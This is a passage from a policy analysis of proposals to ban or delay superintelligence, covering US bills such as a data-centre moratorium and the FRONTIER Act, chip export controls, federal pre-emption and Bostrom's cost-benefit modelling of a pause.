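Sanders had already tried a different approach on 25 March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate. The bill, which went to the commerce committee, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined Sanders in announcing it.

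It is much easier to see whether somebody is building a data centre than whether a model is superintelligent. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each. The second test is the useful one for inspectors, because the bill sets no number for "at scale".

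Twenty megawatts could still power about 28,600 H100s at 700 watts each, or perhaps half that number after allowing for cooling and other equipment. At the speed assumed earlier for illegal training runs, 14,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks.

The moratorium would still allow the use of existing data centres. Companies could continue to train larger models on them, especially by giving a bigger share of their chips to a single run. But the ban on upgrades would prevent them from replacing old chips with better ones, so the limit would tighten over time.

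If compute for the largest models kept growing fivefold a year and methods improved threefold, the combined gain would be 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take about 2.6 years. With compute completely frozen, it would take 6.3 years, as in the earlier example, a delay of roughly 3.7 years. The true effect would probably be smaller at first, because companies have spare capacity to redirect. It could grow later if Gundlach and colleagues are right that progress in methods depends on growing compute. Either way, the moratorium would slow progress toward superintelligence without prohibiting anyone from building it.

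S. 4214 does more than the superintelligence bill to stop the work from moving abroad. It would forbid exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. American export rules already cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so this could be a powerful restriction. It would also affect allies such as Britain and Japan, which could keep buying the hardware only if they had laws like those Sanders wants for the United States.

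Those laws go far beyond safety. The moratorium would end only after Congress had required government approval of AI products before release, prevented job losses, shared AI companies' wealth with the public, protected electricity bills and the climate, given local communities a veto, ended subsidies and guaranteed union jobs. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Somebody who worries mainly about extinction might accept the approval requirement but see the other conditions as obstacles to agreement. People who care far more about their electricity bills than about superintelligence make a wider coalition possible. Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, for example, both oppose data centres.

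Enforcement would be milder than under the superintelligence bill, with no prison terms. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to violators, and would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. These measures may be enough for a policy that governs large, visible buildings.

### Proposals outside the United States

Other countries have moved more cautiously. In Britain, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025. It would create an AI authority to coordinate regulators, but would not ban superintelligence or pause frontier development. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025.

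By then, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call for such rules by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. This suggests interest, but voting for a ban is much riskier politically than signing a statement.

A British ban would directly affect one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. But its American parent company could move the work to California, so Britain might achieve more by offering to join an American ban than by acting first.

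The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same number used in the American bill's pause, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may continue training. The Act does ban some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but these are far easier to define in law than a level of intelligence.

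### Vagueness and the Constitution

Reason objects that the superintelligence bill punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Laws often do this; a person can go to prison for possessing an unlicensed bomb that never explodes. The bill's sponsors compare its penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, the comparison is fair in terms of danger. But no instrument can measure intelligence the way a laboratory can measure uranium enrichment.

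In the United States, a vague ban would raise a constitutional problem as well as a practical one, because a criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk. Whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence seems even harder to judge, since nobody has seen it happen.

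The bill's defenders can cite *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which the Court upheld criminal penalties under competition law even though businesses had to guess whether a jury would find their conduct unreasonable. The list of six traits also gives developers more guidance than the general phrase would alone. The hacking clause would probably survive a challenge, and the compute threshold almost certainly would. The catch-all language is more vulnerable, but Congress could remove it without weakening the bill much.

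Other constitutional objections look weaker. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and in 2005 the Supreme Court let it ban growing marijuana at home for personal medical use. Regulating a training run that costs millions of dollars would be much easier to justify. Companies might demand compensation for models they had to destroy, but in 1887 the Court allowed Kansas to outlaw brewing without compensating the brewers. Free speech is a more serious concern. Courts have treated computer code as speech, but have given governments more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A ban on building a system is therefore legally safer than the draft treaty's restrictions on publishing research, though a ban on sharing a model's weights could still lead to a long court fight.

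### Would the work move abroad?

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* argues that an American ban would be "unilateral disarmament" because China and other rivals are investing heavily. It adds that the United States can't regulate research worldwide, and can't outlaw a form of knowledge any more than it could outlaw mathematics.

A ban could work without suppressing knowledge, because training a frontier model also takes thousands of chips, and the United States has more AI computing power than any other country. American companies could not quickly rebuild their data centres elsewhere, especially if export controls stopped the equipment from leaving. The ban on funding would also make it harder for American investors to pay for the same work overseas.

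The first point is more serious because these measures do little about developers who are already abroad. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a two-and-a-half-year American pause would give it plenty of time to catch up. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the concern that Chinese companies would catch up.

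A domestic law could make a deal with China more likely, because China would see that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies. It would also stop the leading project, which would ease some of the pressure on Chinese developers to hurry. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of the American lead depends mostly on how likely one thinks disaster is.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes a position between the two. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the competition. He and the sponsors seem to disagree mainly about whether the ban or the deal should come first. Representative Ro Khanna, a California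 Democrat, also wants an agreement with China, starting with basic inspections and safety standards.

Congress could combine these ideas by passing the ban now and having it take effect once the president certified that China had adopted a similar one. American companies would know in advance what they might have to give up, and American negotiators would have something definite to offer. But a president who opposed the ban could block it by withholding the certification.

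### A narrower bill

In November Casar began to promote a narrower ban, posting "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. The bill would target the process that many advocates of a halt fear most, and it would not require a new department or a judgement about whether a machine was smarter than people.

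A national ban or pause would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that S. 5493 uses only once and never defines. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model, so a law that banned all such help would stop most current development. A ban only on research without any human involvement would be easy to evade, because a company could ask an employee to approve each result without reading it. Congress might do better to limit how much computing power AI agents can use for AI research. Inspectors could measure that use fairly well from a company's records, provided they could tell research apart from ordinary programming.

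## Would weaker rules delay superintelligence?

Most AI rules that American legislators have passed, or might soon pass, would let companies keep working towards superintelligence. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans or allow audits, and chipmakers would have to keep their best products out of China.

How much a testing rule slows development depends on what a company may do while it waits. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and the government takes a month to test each one. If the company can build the next model during the test, customers get every model a month late but development is just as fast. If it needs approval before it can use one model to build the next, each cycle takes seven months, and six generations take 42 months instead of 36. So a rule that covers only public release does little to delay superintelligence.

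### Testing and the power to block a model

Senator Hawley's bill, S. 2938, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hand over any code, training data and weights that officials requested. A developer who refused, or released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which the largest companies could afford.

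As LegisLetter describes the bill, developers must take part in the programme but need not pass its tests, so a cooperative company could release a model that did badly. The bill might matter more for the permanent rules it could lead to. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for such rules, covering licensing and continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. The department would also have to study options as drastic as nationalisation. The bill has two cosponsors, one from each party, and LegisLetter records no progress since it went to the Senate commerce committee in September 2025.

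Ted Cruz, who chairs that committee, has been negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

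This would be a stronger law than Hawley's because the government could block a release. But the reported power doesn't clearly cover models a company keeps for its own use, including for AI research. The senators were still arguing in September about who would run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by the end of that month. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress on 3 January.

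The US government has already forced AI models off the market under existing law. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the head of Amazon reportedly warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Department of Commerce restored access to Mythos for about 100 vetted American companies and institutions after two weeks of negotiation, then lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

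The delay lasted about two weeks and affected models that Anthropic had already built. It could have been much longer, because White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. If the officials had insisted on it, they would have turned a safety check into an indefinite ban on release. The standard of proof can therefore lengthen a delay far more than the time officials take to run the tests.

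Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself proposed mandatory outside testing earlier that month. The tests would cover risks including autonomous self-improvement, and the government could block high-risk releases. Anthropic objected to the June controls because it wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

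### Audits and published safety plans

State laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

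A company can obey all three laws and still train as large a model as it likes. OpenAI unveiled Astra about eight months after California's law took effect. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office, notes that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the law, but any slowdown was too small to notice.

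Disclosure might still indirectly cause some delay. A company that has to report accidents may take more care to avoid them, and a published promise gives prosecutors something to enforce. But the company writes the promise itself and can usually revise it. These laws would not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its pause commitment in February 2026, as long as it explained the change.

The main federal proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It developed from a 269-page draft they released in June, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House energy and commerce committee. Its sponsors do not present it as a way to slow AI development. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced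 AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, Trahan promises to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year. The largest of these developers would also need an assessment from a government-licensed organisation.

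That organisation would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The test could be strict or lax, depending on the assessor. One who took a 5% chance of human extinction seriously could hardly approve any step towards superintelligence. One who dismissed that chance might weigh risks such as cyberattacks against benefits such as new medicines, and approve nearly everything.

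The bill's strongest provision lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. Orders also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output, which would prevent a company from evading an order through distillation. Violators could pay $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

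An order like this could halt a project for months or years. But the secretary would have to show that the danger was present or impending, and with superintelligence, the danger may become clear only when it is too late. The same section would prevent the president from using any other power to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe, unless another law expressly allowed it. A president who wanted to pause the whole field for that reason would have to justify a separate order against each developer.

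The law also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation models in about two years while staying below the threshold, and so avoid the law entirely. The largest companies would still exceed it, so this weakness matters most for smaller developers catching up.

### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" in his broad sense. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

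The White House set deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. None of the reported commitments limits the size of a training run or the use of AI to do AI research. The accord would therefore delay superintelligence only if an auditor found something alarming and the company chose to stop.

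In their letter of 4 September, the state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked for something much closer to a slowdown. They proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", in which the companies would negotiate a shared pace of development and third parties would verify that they kept to it until safety research caught up.

The delay would depend on the pace the companies chose. At the growth rates assumed earlier for the data centre moratorium, a thousandfold gain would take about 2.6 years. If the companies agreed to no more than double their compute each year, it would take about 3.9 years, a delay of 1.3 years. But a company could leave the agreement whenever it expected to win, and competition law might forbid the agreement. Chinese companies would also have to join or stay well behind. Leading American companies did sign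 a joint document later that month, the White House accord, but it does not set a pace.

### How much chip export controls delay China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with slower connections, to comply with the early rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but it has not tightened the rules consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100.

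Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The controls appear to have greatly reduced China's supply of compute. On 6 November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Some of this gap would exist without the controls, because Nvidia and its suppliers were already well ahead. But without them China could have bought the chips it can't make.

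A rough calculation can turn a compute gap into a delay. Suppose combined growth is 15-fold a year in both countries and their developers use equally good methods. If American developers have *r* times as much compute as Chinese ones, the Chinese lag in years is log *r* ÷ log 15.

| American advantage in compute | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 5 times | 7 months |
| 14 times | 12 months |
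| 100 times | 20 months |
| 870 times | 30 months |

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. That fivefold advantage implies a lag of seven months, close to the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. The match may be partly luck, since the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 would imply a lag of a year. Chinese companies are probably less far behind than that because they rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones and learn from American models, sometimes by distilling them.

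By the same calculation, if the advantage in compute stayed constant, Chinese developers would stay seven months behind but improve just as fast as their rivals. To slow them down year after year, Washington would have to use export controls to keep widening the compute gap.

There is some evidence that the newest rule could do this. In November *The Business Times* cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. This is only a forecast, and a company has reasons to exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes. But it is consistent with a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the chip ban was a bigger problem than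 money.

Chinese companies are also finding substitutes for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a model is less demanding than training one, so this is weaker evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training. But DeepSeek can train its next model on the Nvidia chips it no longer needs to serve customers.

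Enforcement has been uneven too. Lau and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Trump administration had published no additions to its main trade blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Officials had already approved more than 100 companies for listing, including DeepSeek, but these had still not been added. The official in charge had reportedly delayed the updates to avoid raising tensions with China.

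Congress may tighten the rules itself. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes two bills that had been introduced but had not advanced further by August. The RESTRICT Act would ban most sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern, and the GAIN AI Act would require exporters to certify that American buyers have priority. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

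Export controls do not slow American companies, however, and if those companies are ahead, the date of the first superintelligence depends mostly on them. A rule like the GAIN AI Act could speed them up by leaving them more chips. Even a very effective ban on chip sales to China might therefore not delay superintelligence at all.

Export controls could still help if the United States later wanted to pause. A seven-month lead would let American companies pause for about seven months before Chinese companies caught up. But American companies would need about 870 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals to cover the two-and-a-half-year pause that Sanders's bill might bring. Export controls are very unlikely to achieve that, so a long pause would still need China's agreement. Chinese leaders might be less willing to agree if they saw the controls as an attempt to keep them permanently behind.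 Each year of restrictions also gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

### A start on monitoring, or permission to race?

Many people who want a halt still support weaker rules. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a letter to Senate leaders signed by 20 organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, and by Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, but not for a ban (ARI, 2026).

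Weaker rules have practical value because a government can't stop dangerous training if it doesn't know who is doing it. Audits and incident reports would teach officials how frontier companies work, and licences for overseas data centres should help them see who is using large amounts of compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find and gather their chips, which would be far easier for a country that already kept good records. If a more serious accident changed opinion in Congress, an existing agency with inspectors and an emergency power could act within days, whereas a new department might take years to set up.

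Other supporters of a halt worry that weak rules would make the race look safe. A company could advertise a clean audit while building more dangerous systems, and legislators could say they had dealt with the problem. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the White House accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, which would reduce their incentive to be careful. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers would still be the first to decide whether a high-risk model's benefits justified releasing it.

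The measures differ too much for either view to be right about all of them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be a step towards a halt, because it reaches training and internal use. California's incident reports are a smaller step, since they give officials information but no way to stop a project. The accord so far looks much more like the permission that critics fear, because its auditors work for the companies and nobody has announced a penalty for ignoring them.

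### Why federal pre-emption matters to both sides

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that many in the AI industry want it because following different rules in each state is expensive, and that Trump officials say it would help innovation. Activists on the left and right have wanted to keep strong state rules. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter", and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

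States have passed safety laws for frontier AI, but Congress has not. For supporters of delay, a weak federal law could be worse than none if it cancelled the state laws and stopped states from passing stronger ones. ARI and its allies asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would block state laws on a narrower set of subjects, mainly disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but with no end date. According to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. The group still signed the September letter asking Congress to let states go further.

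Carson mainly objects to the timing of the federal bill, which would override state laws immediately, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. Developers would also have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. For at least that year, the public could know less about frontier companies than it does now. The bill blocks only "new substantive obligations", so states might argue that their existing laws survive, but companies would probably challenge those laws in court.

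The wording would also keep a state that wanted to stop superintelligence on its own from requiring developers to get approval before training a model. The state might still be able to impose a fixed cap on training compute, because a cap isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. A cap in California would cover several of the leading companies, although they could move their training runs to another state.

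Pre-emption is also the main thing Congress can offer the industry in return for binding federal rules. Gold reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has urged Congress to act quickly and prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". If Congress granted pre-emption in exchange for audits, legislators who want a strong federal power to stop dangerous training would have much less left to bargain with. They could protect themselves by delaying pre-emption until federal inspectors were at work and by giving it an end date.

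## What would delay cost?

Opponents of delay can accept that superintelligence might be very dangerous and still argue that waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that much better science might cure. A pause would let those deaths continue in order to reduce a risk that nobody can measure. AI might also advance faster after the pause than it did before, and governments might keep the powers they took to enforce it. Legislators would also be spending time on a predicted harm instead of the harm AI does now.

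Most of these costs are real, so supporters of delay have to show that the harm it would prevent is greater. Whether it is depends heavily on how a government designs the delay.

### Benefits the world would go without

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, calls a ban "a profound mistake" in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), published the day the two sponsors announced their bill. He expects more capable AI to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and he wants safety research to continue alongside development. He considers many of the worst risks speculative and says China would not stop developing AI.

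Castro doesn't estimate the size of the benefits, which are also partly speculative. How much of them a country would lose depends on the policy. Under the draft treaty, for example, people could keep using today's models and specialised medical systems, so the world would lose only what more general AI could add, though that might still be a great deal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to bring the dangers of superintelligence to public attention, but he thinks a long delay could easily do more harm than good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching immediately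 carries a risk *x* of extinction, it gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 unless *x* is above 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This comparison is between launching now and never launching, so it counts against a permanent ban much more than against a pause. Bostrom also works out how long it would be best to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. The table gives some of his results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

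| Risk of extinction at the start | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom's model seems to overstate the harm of a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be about 200 million in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The rate is this low because most people alive today are fairly young. With the real death rate in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year rises from eight months to roughly a decade.

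The results also depend on value judgments. In the basic model, if the risk is 50% and safety research achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and says that future generations would need a separate analysis. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made extinction less likely.

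Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgery comparison has a moral weakness, since a patient takes the risk for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would take it for everyone. But Bostrom replies, uncomfortably for supporters of delay, that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait than the healthy and comfortable people who write most AI policy.

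He recommends that developers move quickly to AGI and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### The jump when a pause ends

A pause on large training runs may not stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving methods. When the pause ends, developers could use the chips and methods accumulated during it, which researchers call an overhang, in one enormous run. Several years of progress might then arrive within months, leaving little time to notice problems.

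The table shows how much more effective compute the first run after a pause could use than the last one before it. It assumes that compute for the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year and that methods would improve threefold.

| What accumulates during the pause | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 870 times | 760,000 times |
| Chips only | 56 times | 3,100 times |
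| Methods only | 16 times | 240 times |
| Neither | No jump | No jump |

These are upper limits. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train bigger models, and they would need time to learn how to use so much computing power at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a developer would catch up with its old trend after a pause or merely resume its old rate of progress, in which case there would be no jump. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* looks for precedents and finds none. That is mildly reassuring, though few technologies have had a pause like the ones proposed for AI.

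The jump would also be smaller if capping compute slowed progress in methods, but researchers disagree about whether it would. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past innovations and the compute used to develop them, and concludes that caps alone would be unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

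A jump is not necessarily more dangerous than steady progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month climb from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A year's pause at the start lowers that chance by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the developer then passes more quickly through the stages at which its systems are dangerous to run. This result assumes that the speed of each advance doesn't affect how dangerous it is. If faster advances are more dangerous, which is the premise of the overhang argument, the pause could raise the risk.

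Governments can avoid most of the jump by controlling how a pause ends. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips to follow its original path, instead of the half it would have needed without the delay. A rule limiting it to that eighth would prevent the burst. Raising a training cap in small steps could have much the same effect.

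The draft treaty makes this possible, since its cap stays in force until the Council changes it. Its research limits would also slow the accumulation of ideas, but chip factories would keep running. Sanders's data centre moratorium would freeze most of the hardware but not the ideas. The pause in the superintelligence bill restricts large training runs but lets both hardware and ideas accumulate, so its safety would depend on the new department approving larger models gradually. A pause with a fixed end date and no rules afterwards is the worst design, although the jump after a pause of only six months would be about fourfold.

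Accumulated chips could also undermine an agreement before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke a joint pause. After two years of growing compute, it would need less than six months, leaving the leader less time to respond. By about month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32, still well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed for 2035 to 2040.

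### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could misuse the draft treaty's controls on chips and researchers. They note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including within its own borders, and restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons. These precedents suggest that the new powers are feasible, but expanding the government's existing powers could still cause harm.

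The officials enforcing a halt would know where all the AI chips were and could seize them, so they would be unusually well placed to break the halt and build superintelligence for themselves. This weakens the better argument for a halt, which is that a race could leave superintelligence in a few private hands, while a halt would give governments time to decide who should control it.

The necessary surveillance could also grow over time. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If methods improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower that limit to about one chip after two and a half years to get the same protection. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable. A long halt would therefore force governments either to monitor more computers or to suppress more of the research that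 improves these methods.

Bostrom sees a similar dilemma in enforcing a global ban. Strict enforcement might slowly lead to a totalitarian system, and it would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban outlived its purpose. Loose enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states. An exemption for national security could be worse, since it would move AI from companies into armed forces, with less public scrutiny and a greater risk that someone would use it to seize power.

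Joint international control is probably the most useful of the safeguards that Scher and colleagues suggest, because neither the United States nor China would want the other to abuse its position. But each might tolerate what the other did to its own citizens. Legislators could also make domestic powers expire unless they voted to renew them, which would protect liberty better but make the halt less durable.

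### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, blame Jacob Coxon's resignation post for a "mass panic" that makes good policy harder. Writing in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, they say Congress should use existing laws instead. They suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want a slowdown because the companies are spending investors' money so quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just argued that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate on a slower pace, which Wimbish and Dayen see as the beginning of a cartel.

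Some critics suspect that AI companies' warnings are an excuse for running out of money. This is reasonable, because if every company trained fewer models, all of them could save money without losing ground to one another. But other critics suspect the companies of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors, and it is hard to see the same warnings as both an excuse and a sales pitch. A financial motive also doesn't show that a warning is false, and Hinton and Bengio, who have no frontier company to rescue, give similar warnings. Financial motives are a better reason to distrust the companies' preferred remedy, especially if it exempts them from competition law, than to dismiss the danger.

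The idea that existing law is enough has official support. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that in early September all the G20's members endorsed principles that advise against AI-only regulators and favour existing rules for each sector. Relying on existing rules could work well for fraud, monopoly and unsafe products, and laws against hacking already cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late if the harm is extinction. Officials can sometimes move faster under existing law, as they did with the export controls on Anthropic in June, but those controls applied to models the company had already trained.

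In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments testing whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract people from its present harms. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about Congress, where committees have limited time and a fight over a ban could easily displace a bill on something else.

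### A break-even test

Delay is worth its cost when

*reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > benefits forgone.*

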